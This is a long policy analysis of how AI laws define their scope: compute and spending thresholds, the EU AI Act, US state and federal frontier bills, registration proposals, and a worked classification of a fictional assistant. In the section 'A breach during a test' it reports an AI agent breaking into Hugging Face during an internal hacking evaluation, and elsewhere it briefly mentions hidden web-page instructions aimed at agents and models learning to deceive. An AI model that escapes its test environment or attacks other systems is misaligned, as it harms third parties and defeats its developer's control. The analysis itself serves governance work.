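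A better way to address the incentive not to test is to separate the duty to test from the consequences of the result. Compute, or spending on training, can determine who must test, because a developer has a compute figure whether or not it tests its model. The results can then determine which further duties apply. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute as a useful first screen that can't govern what happens after training. The threshold for testing would have to be well below the compute or spending of frontier models to catch efficient ones, so the required tests would have to be cheap enough for the many developers whose models prove unremarkable.

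### Combining compute, benchmarks and reach

Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops suggested supplementing compute with benchmark scores, development cost and a model's place in society, which a regulator could measure by the model's number of users. They saw two ways to combine these criteria. A legislature could set a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to bring in more models, or it could start with a broad definition and let companies show that they should be excluded.

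The AI Act does some of both. A provider above 10^25 can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
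- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

The second company's model was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and has no test results. If 12,000 European businesses use it to run agents that browse the web and execute code, the Commission has grounds to designate it without relying on anything the company chose to measure. The AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The upper-tier duties would start when the Commission informed the company of its decision, and the company could ask for a reassessment after six months.

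Designation deals with most of the objections to a compute threshold, including those about distillation and computation at the time of use, because the Commission can look at what the model does. Its weakness is that some of the evidence arrives late. A developer can calculate before training begins that a model will take 4 × 10^24 operations, but the model can have 12,000 business customers only after release, when anyone may already have copied the weights of an open model. The Annex also doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so a company with a small, capable and popular model can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate it.

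The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, but it also lets the Commission consider reach when it designates a model. A mediocre model with ten million users can spread an error widely, but this is a different danger from the one posed by a highly capable model with fifty users who all work in one laboratory. A popular but unremarkable model therefore fits the tier badly, and the platform rules that already apply to ChatGPT search probably suit it better. Several US states have paired compute with a different measure, the developer's size, which a regulator can check without testing a model or counting its users.

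## Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that, besides ease of measurement, another reason to regulate the developer is that some dangers of advanced AI do not belong to any one model. It proposes a frontier AI law that would apply to large developers, of which it counts five to ten in the United States, and govern each company's overall conduct.

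### Dangers that belong to no single model

A law that only makes developers test and document their models would not protect against failures in how a developer runs its company. For example, a developer might discover a much cheaper way to train powerful models, guard the method badly and lose it to a foreign government. That government could then build dangerous models of its own, even if nothing was wrong with the developer's. The law also would not stop an employee from sabotaging the company's safety systems, or managers from quietly abolishing the committee meant to catch that employee.

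Other dangers involve several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent without secret data about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such data. Each may be fairly safe alone but unsafe when combined with the other. Dozens of small models working in parallel could also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below a compute threshold.

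A developer might also use a model without releasing it, for example to trade on financial markets. The risk then depends partly on the staff, software and trading strategies around the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules about use are no better suited to these dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers can hardly detect this and may be among the victims. They also argue, citing Texas's HB 1709 as an example, that rules about use can burden far more businesses than rules for developers would.

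Most of these examples are hypothetical, and a law about models can cover some of them. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the models and their hardware from attack. The argument for regulating the developer is strongest in cases of stolen methods and disloyal staff, where the law would have to regulate something other than a model.

### Banks and drugs

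US law supervises banks largely as firms, with many duties that depend on a bank's size, but it approves drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how each product can become dangerous. A savings account is safe until the bank starts taking reckless risks with the money, which it can do at any time without changing the account's terms. What a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. Banks also change their products often, while drug development is slow and the process changes little from year to year.

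An assistant that runs on its developer's computers is more like the savings account. The developer can change it at any time, and attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. Its safety therefore depends on whether the developer keeps watching for attacks and repairing weaknesses.

Neither industry is regulated in only one way, since the FDA also inspects drug factories and consumer law governs individual bank products. The comparison with banks also breaks down when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can then do little to make the downloaded copies safer or more dangerous, so a published model is closer to a pill, and a check before release matters more than supervision afterwards.

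### A trigger of $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A legislature could choose another amount, or count only spending on computing.

Proponents of regulating the developer expect a threshold based on the company to need fewer updates than one based on training compute, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A high threshold would also exempt small firms and let the government concentrate its few experts where they are most useful.

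However, the law has to define which spending counts. In the sample wording, covered research aims to produce models that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks", solve problems in several domains, and reason or adapt at least as well as a typical person. This is close to the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and like that definition, it leaves open how wide the range must be. A company could spend $2 billion on a model that designs viruses without being covered by the law, because the model does only one kind of work.

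The definition also creates an accounting problem. Suppose a company spends $700 million a year on a language model, $2 billion on software that selects advertisements, and $400 million on chips and engineers that both projects share. If all the shared cost counts towards the language model, covered spending is $1.1 billion and the law applies. If the company divides the shared cost in proportion to the two budgets, covered spending is about $804 million and the law doesn't apply.

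These difficulties are smaller than the ones a model-by-model definition creates. Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general models and spend a great deal on them. Generality would still be hard to define, but a vague definition would matter only for a few companies near the threshold.

Regulating the company also avoids a problem with reporting requirements. A rule that requires a report for each new model has to define when a model is new, which is hard when developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a developer to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models. Between those reports, the developer would also report major decisions, whatever it calls them.

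### Affiliates, small firms and published weights

A developer could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. With so few firms at the frontier, a regulator would probably notice if one suddenly divided its research. This reply is convincing, and newer laws and bills add affiliates' figures together. A partnership between independent companies, where one pays for the computing and the other does the research, is harder to handle because neither controls the other.

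Small firms are a more serious problem. If the cost of dangerous abilities fell sevenfold a year, as Mertens and colleagues estimated for modest test scores, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $10 million in two years, even if computing got no cheaper. Its developer could be far too small to meet any of the spending thresholds under discussion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. If only a manageable number of firms could build such models, a second set of rules might cover them. If too many could, a government might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They are more confident in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

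Published weights make the objection stronger, because someone who downloads a model spends almost nothing on research. Supervising the original developer can help only before publication, and a US law may be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan's best reply is that supervising the largest companies would still be necessary, since new dangers will probably appear in their models first. That justifies regulating large developers, but some other rule has to cover the risks this approach misses.

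### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that bases a developer's duties on its model's training compute and its own size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations is a frontier developer, and most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. According to the same analysis, the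 bill's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits to answer opponents' concerns.

Illinois revived that idea in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Act requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

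New York's RAISE Act also takes effect in January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, so a large developer could hardly avoid all three. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework.

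The three laws mainly require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. None of them sets up a system for approving models or blocking their release. A developer with weak rules can comply, and even the Illinois auditor checks compliance, not whether the rules are good enough.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors and trained the most capable model in the world, but sells nothing. Under the state laws it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so most of the duties don't apply to it. A trigger based on spending, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would cover it.

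### Federal bills and the ARI blueprint

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but its members had proposed several. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill uses the same compute threshold as the states and also sorts developers by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months, and the thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, while a licensed outside organisation would continually assess the very large ones.

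The bill counts all spending on AI development, so the company with the advertising software would not have to divide its shared costs. The test for generality is instead in the definition of a foundation model, which must be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A company whose models fail that test would not be covered, however much it spends. The laboratory with no revenue would be a frontier developer but not a large one, as it is under the state laws.

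FRONTIER also lacks some of the benefits that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped for. The framework has to cover each of a developer's frontier models, and its cybersecurity section addresses model weights but not secret training methods. An official would have to write criteria for when a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new risk assessment. That official could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if dangerous models became much cheaper.

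*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets a lower spending threshold and ignores revenue. The law would cover a developer that has trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. The laboratory with no revenue would meet both conditions. But a company that spent $2 billion a year on many efficient models, each just below 10^26, would meet only the spending condition, so the law would not cover it. ARI proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

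Two stronger bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a day after Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a revised version of FRONTIER that Trahan is now promoting. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the states' frontier laws, but the revised version, like the other two bills, would let states keep stronger laws.

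| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | Internal use | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | California requires regular summaries of the risks | No power to approve or block models |
| ARI blueprint | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in yearly training spending | Counts as deployment | Development, internal use or release, in an emergency and subject to a court |
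| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, in tiers by revenue and AI spending | Large developers report the risks | Development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | The licence concerns release | Release of any covered model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of frontier models | Government testing comes first | Release of dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

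The MONITOR Act resembles drug regulation because a developer would need approval before releasing each model. The SAFE AI Act is closer to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in control of its research. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a rule has to apply to a company because it limits growth in capabilities from one model to the next.

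The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, developers may have released several more generations of models.

Emergency powers need limits too, as the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic got no hearing, and the government had no deadline for seeking court approval. Under ARI's blueprint, only named senior officials could issue an emergency order, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

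A pure company-based rule can be much broader than any of these. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which every AI company would need a charter, as national banks do. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that builds its own fraud detection model would need a second charter. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, though imperfect, would exclude that bank.

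### A breach during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The breach began during an internal evaluation of the agent's hacking ability, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply only if the system cost over $100 million to train, an operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and the incident occurs outside structured testing. The bill would therefore not cover the breach at Hugging Face.

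The state laws might not have required a report either. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares California's and New York's laws with an earlier federal draft, notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that three of FRONTIER's four kinds of incident require no harm, including loss of control of a model. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company probably qualifies as an incident under FRONTIER.

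This incident supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument better than their hypothetical examples do. Requiring OpenAI to test models before release would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was already testing. Even the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment could cause a similar incident if the developer ran them in an insecure environment. The law would have to regulate how the company conducts its experiments, and it could do that without deciding which model was responsible.

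### The risk of capture

A regulator that supervises only five or ten companies will depend on them for information, and probably for staff. It may come to see the industry's problems as the companies do, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan say little about this, although the objection applies to their comparison with banks. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they examined.

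AI developers are already trying to influence the law. OpenAI supports FRONTIER, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the Anthropic draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Legislators can reject the draft. Lobbying for a weak law is also different from capturing a regulator, though if such a law passed, its regulator would have little power.

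The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has also warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because new competitors can't afford to comply (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A high threshold would largely avoid this problem, since new competitors would be exempt until they were large. But it would not reduce the risk of regulatory capture and may increase it, because the regulator would have fewer companies to compare.

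ARI proposes several safeguards. A dedicated government team would examine each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and its members would rotate. The rules would restrict staff from moving between the regulator and the companies. If private auditors later took over some of the work, developers would pay the auditors' fees into a fund that the regulator controls, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the final phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

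These precautions are sensible, especially the second auditor, because a large difference between the two reports would show the regulator where to look. They help less with a shortage of expertise. If almost everyone who understands the most advanced models works for a developer, rules about changing jobs will also keep out some of the people the regulator most needs.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, offers a different solution, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Licensed private regulators would then compete to turn those goals into technical rules and apply them to developers. FRONTIER's licensed assessors are a limited version of this. The competition could produce better tests, but if developers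 choose their own regulator, they have a reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield proposes private regulators because the government lacks expertise, but it would still need some of that expertise to check their results and withdraw licences.

### Registration

Whichever trigger a legislature chooses, officials have to know which companies and models exist. The United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices, but Hadfield points out that it has no registration system specifically for AI. She proposes one for frontier models and another for agents.

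Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed in 2023 that developers register each frontier model with the government before offering it in the country. A developer would disclose the model's training compute, number of parameters and data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The information would be confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. The proposed threshold was just above GPT-4, which marked the limit of what officials then knew about, not the point at which models become dangerous.

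Commercial buyers would do most of the enforcement. They would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, and would face penalties if they did not. A foreign developer that ignored the registry would lose its business customers. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model. Software might check the registry each time a company sends a request through an API.

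The EU's AI Act includes a small part of this idea. Once the high-risk rules apply, public authorities may not use a high-risk system that the Act requires to be registered in the EU's database but that isn't. Private employers have no equivalent duty, so the insurance broker with 60 staff could buy a hiring tool without checking whether it is registered.

Registration could help enforce almost any category. A medical regulator could see which devices rely on a model that has just changed, and export officials could publish a restriction where every customer would see it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, FRONTIER would create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners. That would help officials count affiliates together, but buyers could not use it to determine whether a particular model is safe to use.

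The system would work best for models that companies sell. If a developer uses a model only internally, no customer checks its registration, so suspending the registration would have no automatic effect. Criminals who have downloaded a model's weights will not check either. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a downloaded model for its own purposes should have to check. If it does not, many companies could avoid the registry by switching to open models. Officials would also have to decide when a fine-tuned model needs a new registration, the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

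Agents also need registration so that others can identify who is responsible for them. Suppose the broker's agent orders 60 laptops from a supplier, using an email address it created that morning, and nobody pays. The supplier can't sue until it knows whom to sue. Companies avoid this problem by registering a name and an address where others can deliver legal papers. Hadfield would similarly require every agent to carry an identity that leads to a responsible person or company, and would require anyone who deals with an agent to check it. The supplier would then have identified the broker before accepting the order.

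Hadfield also thinks agents might eventually need legal personhood, which would let them own property, make contracts and be sued directly. That is a separate and much more doubtful step. Suing an agent with no money would be useless, so the law would have to make it hold assets or insurance, and a careless company might use the agent to avoid liability. A registry that names the company avoids these problems, but it does not settle how the company and the model's developer should share the loss if the agent ordered 60 laptops when the broker had asked for six.

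## Classifying one assistant under every category: a worked example

A developer's lawyers have to classify the same assistant under every category at once, often using the same few facts. The assistant in this example is fictional, as are its developer and the hospital that adapts it.

The model has 400 billion parameters, all active for every token, and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Post-training (everything after the first large training run, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) adds 20% to the compute. The assistant has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and 30 million of them use its web search.

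The developer is a Californian company that spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research, including more than $100 million on training, and earns $700 million. It sells the assistant for office work. Its terms, advertising and technical documents all exclude medical uses and the other high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act. A Dutch hospital uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune the model anyway, so that it can sort emergency patients by urgency.

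### Training compute

The usual estimate, six times parameters times tokens, gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

3.6 × 10^25 × 1.2 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP with post-training

The total is more than four times the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and less than half the 10^26 threshold used in US state laws and several federal proposals. An error of 30%, the largest the Commission accepts, would not move it across either threshold.

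The total depends on all the parameters being active. The European Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for each token, but many models use only some of them. If a tenth of this model's parameters were active, the total would be about 4.3 × 10^24 and the EU's presumption of systemic risk would not apply.

The developer has to report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the figure. It can also argue that the model is not among the most advanced, though it bears the burden of proof. The argument has a fair chance, because the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and a model at 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP is only mid-sized by late 2026.

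### The hospital's two possible roles

The hospital used 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a model of this size on about 4.2 billion tokens of hospital text. The one-third threshold for becoming a model provider is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1,400 times what the hospital used. Even the fallback threshold, a third of 10^25 FLOP, is more than 300 times what it used.

If the hospital fine-tunes through an API, the developer may count as the one modifying the model, because the Commission treats control of the weights as a possible deciding factor. The hospital's work would then add about 0.02% to the developer's total.

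Whether the hospital is the provider of a high-risk *system* depends on the assistant's intended purpose, not on compute. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients. Because the developer excluded that use, the hospital has changed the assistant's intended purpose by using it for triage and probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The customer might still be the provider even if the developer had advertised the assistant for triage. The assistant would then already be high-risk, but a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider. Fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification unless the developer had planned for it in its original assessment.

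### Thirty million users or sixty million

The top tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA) starts at 45 million monthly users. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) confirms that a search engine's users are only the people who submit a query and see indexed content. The assistant has 30 million such users a month, so it stays out of the top tier.

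The same document contains a weak argument for 60 million. An online marketplace that sells its own goods beside other traders' goods must count every visitor, because anyone who opens the shared page sees the traders' listings too. The assistant's chat and search also share a page, but someone who asks for a poem and triggers no search sees nothing the assistant has indexed. Thirty million fits the wording of the law better, although the Commission's answers do not bind the courts.

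The developer should also check how it arrived at 30 million. If it counted only people who pressed a search button, it left out everyone for whom the assistant searched automatically. Another 15 million such people would bring the total to 45 million without any dispute about what the law means.

### Spending, revenue and combined triggers

The developer's revenue of $700 million exceeds the $500 million threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but those laws apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. ARI's proposed federal law would not cover the developer either, because it spends enough on training to meet one of the law's two conditions but its model is too small to meet the other. The FRONTIER Act would also not apply, because the model was trained with too little compute.

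Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover the developer because its $1.4 billion in yearly spending on general AI research exceeds their $1 billion threshold. The combined triggers may work better for checking the most capable models before release, but they work worse for protecting valuable training methods, which a company with this budget could well have.

### The results

The table adds the categories that do not depend on a number.

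| Category | Deciding fact | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model with systemic risk | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Yes, by presumption | The Commission accepts that the model is not among the most advanced |
| EU provider of a new model (hospital) | 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning | No | Fine-tuning with more than 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| EU high-risk system (developer's version) | All the documents exclude high-risk uses | Probably not | Advertising that promotes such a use |
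| EU high-risk system (hospital's version) | It sorts emergency patients | Probably, with the hospital as provider | Limiting it to a task such as formatting records |
| EU very large search engine | 30 million search users | No | Counting all 60 million users, or growth to 45 million search users |
| US common carrier | It composes its own answers | No | A new statute |
| US state frontier laws, ARI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act | Training compute below 10^26 FLOP | No | Post-training of about 1.8 times pre-training |
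| Proposed $1 billion spending trigger | $1.4 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Showing that at least $400 million went to narrow systems |
| Product | In the EU, it is software; in the US, whether the claim concerns its design | Yes in the EU, if released after 9 December 2026; probably in the US, for design claims | In the US, higher courts treating assistants as services |
| Licensed profession (US) | Whether software that advises one person can "practise" | Unsettled | A court ruling or a statute would settle it |
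| Medical device | The use its maker intends | Probably not for the developer's version; probably for the hospital's | The developer advertises diagnosis, or the hospital stops using its version for triage |
| Controlled export (US) | Model weights are not on the control list, and the developer has received no letter | No licence needed | A letter from the Commerce Department |

A lawyer can work out how close the assistant is to the numerical thresholds, but nobody outside the government can do the same for export control. ARI's blueprint describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". The developer can therefore rely much less on the "no" in the last row than on the "no" for search engines.

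### Raising post-training to twice pre-training

Suppose the developer now runs far more reinforcement learning on the same model, until post-training has used twice as much compute as pre-training:

3.6 × 10^25 + 7.2 × 10^25 = 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP

The assistant's name, price and users stay the same. In the EU, the model remains in the systemic-risk tier, though the developer will find it harder to argue that the model is unremarkable when its training compute is nearly eleven times the threshold. The hospital is even further from becoming a model provider, because the threshold for that is a third of the original model's training compute, which is now 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

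The change is much greater in the United States. The developer now has a frontier model and enough revenue to be a large frontier developer in California, so the state's heavier duties apply to it. The developer would also meet both of ARI's conditions and qualify as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The result under the $1 billion spending trigger doesn't change.

Illinois and New York follow in January 2027, but Levi and colleagues report that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. The developer's yearly training spending may cover several models, so its lawyers need a separate compute cost for this one.

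The new result is also fragile, because an overestimate of 8% would put the true total at the threshold. It depends on what each state counts, too. Secure Privacy reads California's law as including later fine-tuning and material modifications. If a state counted only the first training run, the model's total would still be 3.6 × 10^25.

Smaller differences could matter too. Suppose the developer spent 12% of its post-training compute on generating synthetic data. A state that excluded that compute would get a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states with apparently identical thresholds could disagree in this way about the same model.

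### A gap

Someone with diabetes in Ohio asks the developer's version of the assistant how much insulin to take. The assistant is probably not a medical device, because the developer excludes medical uses. No court has decided whether it can practise medicine. Product law may help, but only after an injury, and nobody clearly has a duty to check the dose beforehand.

A lawyer can find such gaps by starting with a particular harm and looking for a company that must act to prevent it. A "yes" somewhere in the table doesn't establish that such a company exists. For example, the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to this model, but they concern large-scale dangers and would hardly address one patient's dose.

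The check has to be repeated for each place where people use the assistant. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. Before the extra post-training, this developer has to assess its model's systemic risks under the EU's rules but has no comparable duty in California, where it is based.

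### Duplicated duties

If the Commission counted all 60 million users, the developer would have to assess systemic risks under both the AI Act and the DSA. The law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties do not match exactly. Some of the work would overlap, such as testing whether the model helps people manipulate voters, but the DSA also requires independent audits and access for researchers.

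Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the developer of a model that forms part of a designated search engine is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties through its DSA risk assessment. The presumption doesn't apply if the model has significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with building weapons is likely such a risk, so the developer could not rely on the DSA assessment alone.

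To avoid repeating work, the developer can list each duty with the risk it concerns, the evidence it requires, the deadline and the authority that receives the result. If two duties require the same evidence, one test can serve both. After the extra post-training, a single safety framework could probably satisfy most of the requirements in California, New York and Illinois, but the Illinois audit would still be separate work.

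### Escape by relabelling

If the developer's terms say "not for medical use" but its sales staff show the assistant to emergency departments, the disclaimer alone would not keep the assistant out of the EU's high-risk rules. If the hospital instead used one tool to extract symptoms and another to rank patients, it would still be unlikely to avoid those rules, because the Commission's draft treats combined hiring tools as a whole, and the same reasoning should apply to triage.

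Companies can also change their own classification by restructuring. If the developer split its research equally between two sister companies, each would spend $700 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold. A law can prevent this by adding affiliates' figures together, as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) does for revenue.

One check is to classify the assistant twice, first from the company's documents and then from sales demonstrations, usage records and the group's combined accounts, with product names and disclaimers removed. A difference between the two results does not prove evasion, since intended-purpose tests legitimately depend on what the maker writes. The hospital, for example, has changed the purpose the developer set.

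### A classification left stale after an update

In the example, the developer can become a large frontier developer without launching a new product or winning a customer. User numbers can change just as quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports that ChatGPT search had 11.2 million EU users in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. The invented assistant needs to grow by only half to reach 45 million users.

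The laws require some rechecking. In the EU, search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and model providers must keep a running total of compute. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The National Law Review notes that California's technology department must also review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes.

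A sensible file records the date of each result and how far it falls below the threshold. Before the extra post-training, the developer is 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP below the US threshold and 15 million search users below the DSA's. With these margins on file, engineers can see before they start a training run whether it will cross a threshold. This matters because California's definition includes anyone who has "initiated" the training of a frontier model, so the duties arguably begin before the total reaches 10^26 FLOP.

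The hospital needs its own check because its triage results come from the old model. Its contract should require notice before the developer changes or withdraws that model. If the hospital moves to the new version, it should repeat its fine-tuning and tests before using that version on patients, even though the legal category has not changed.
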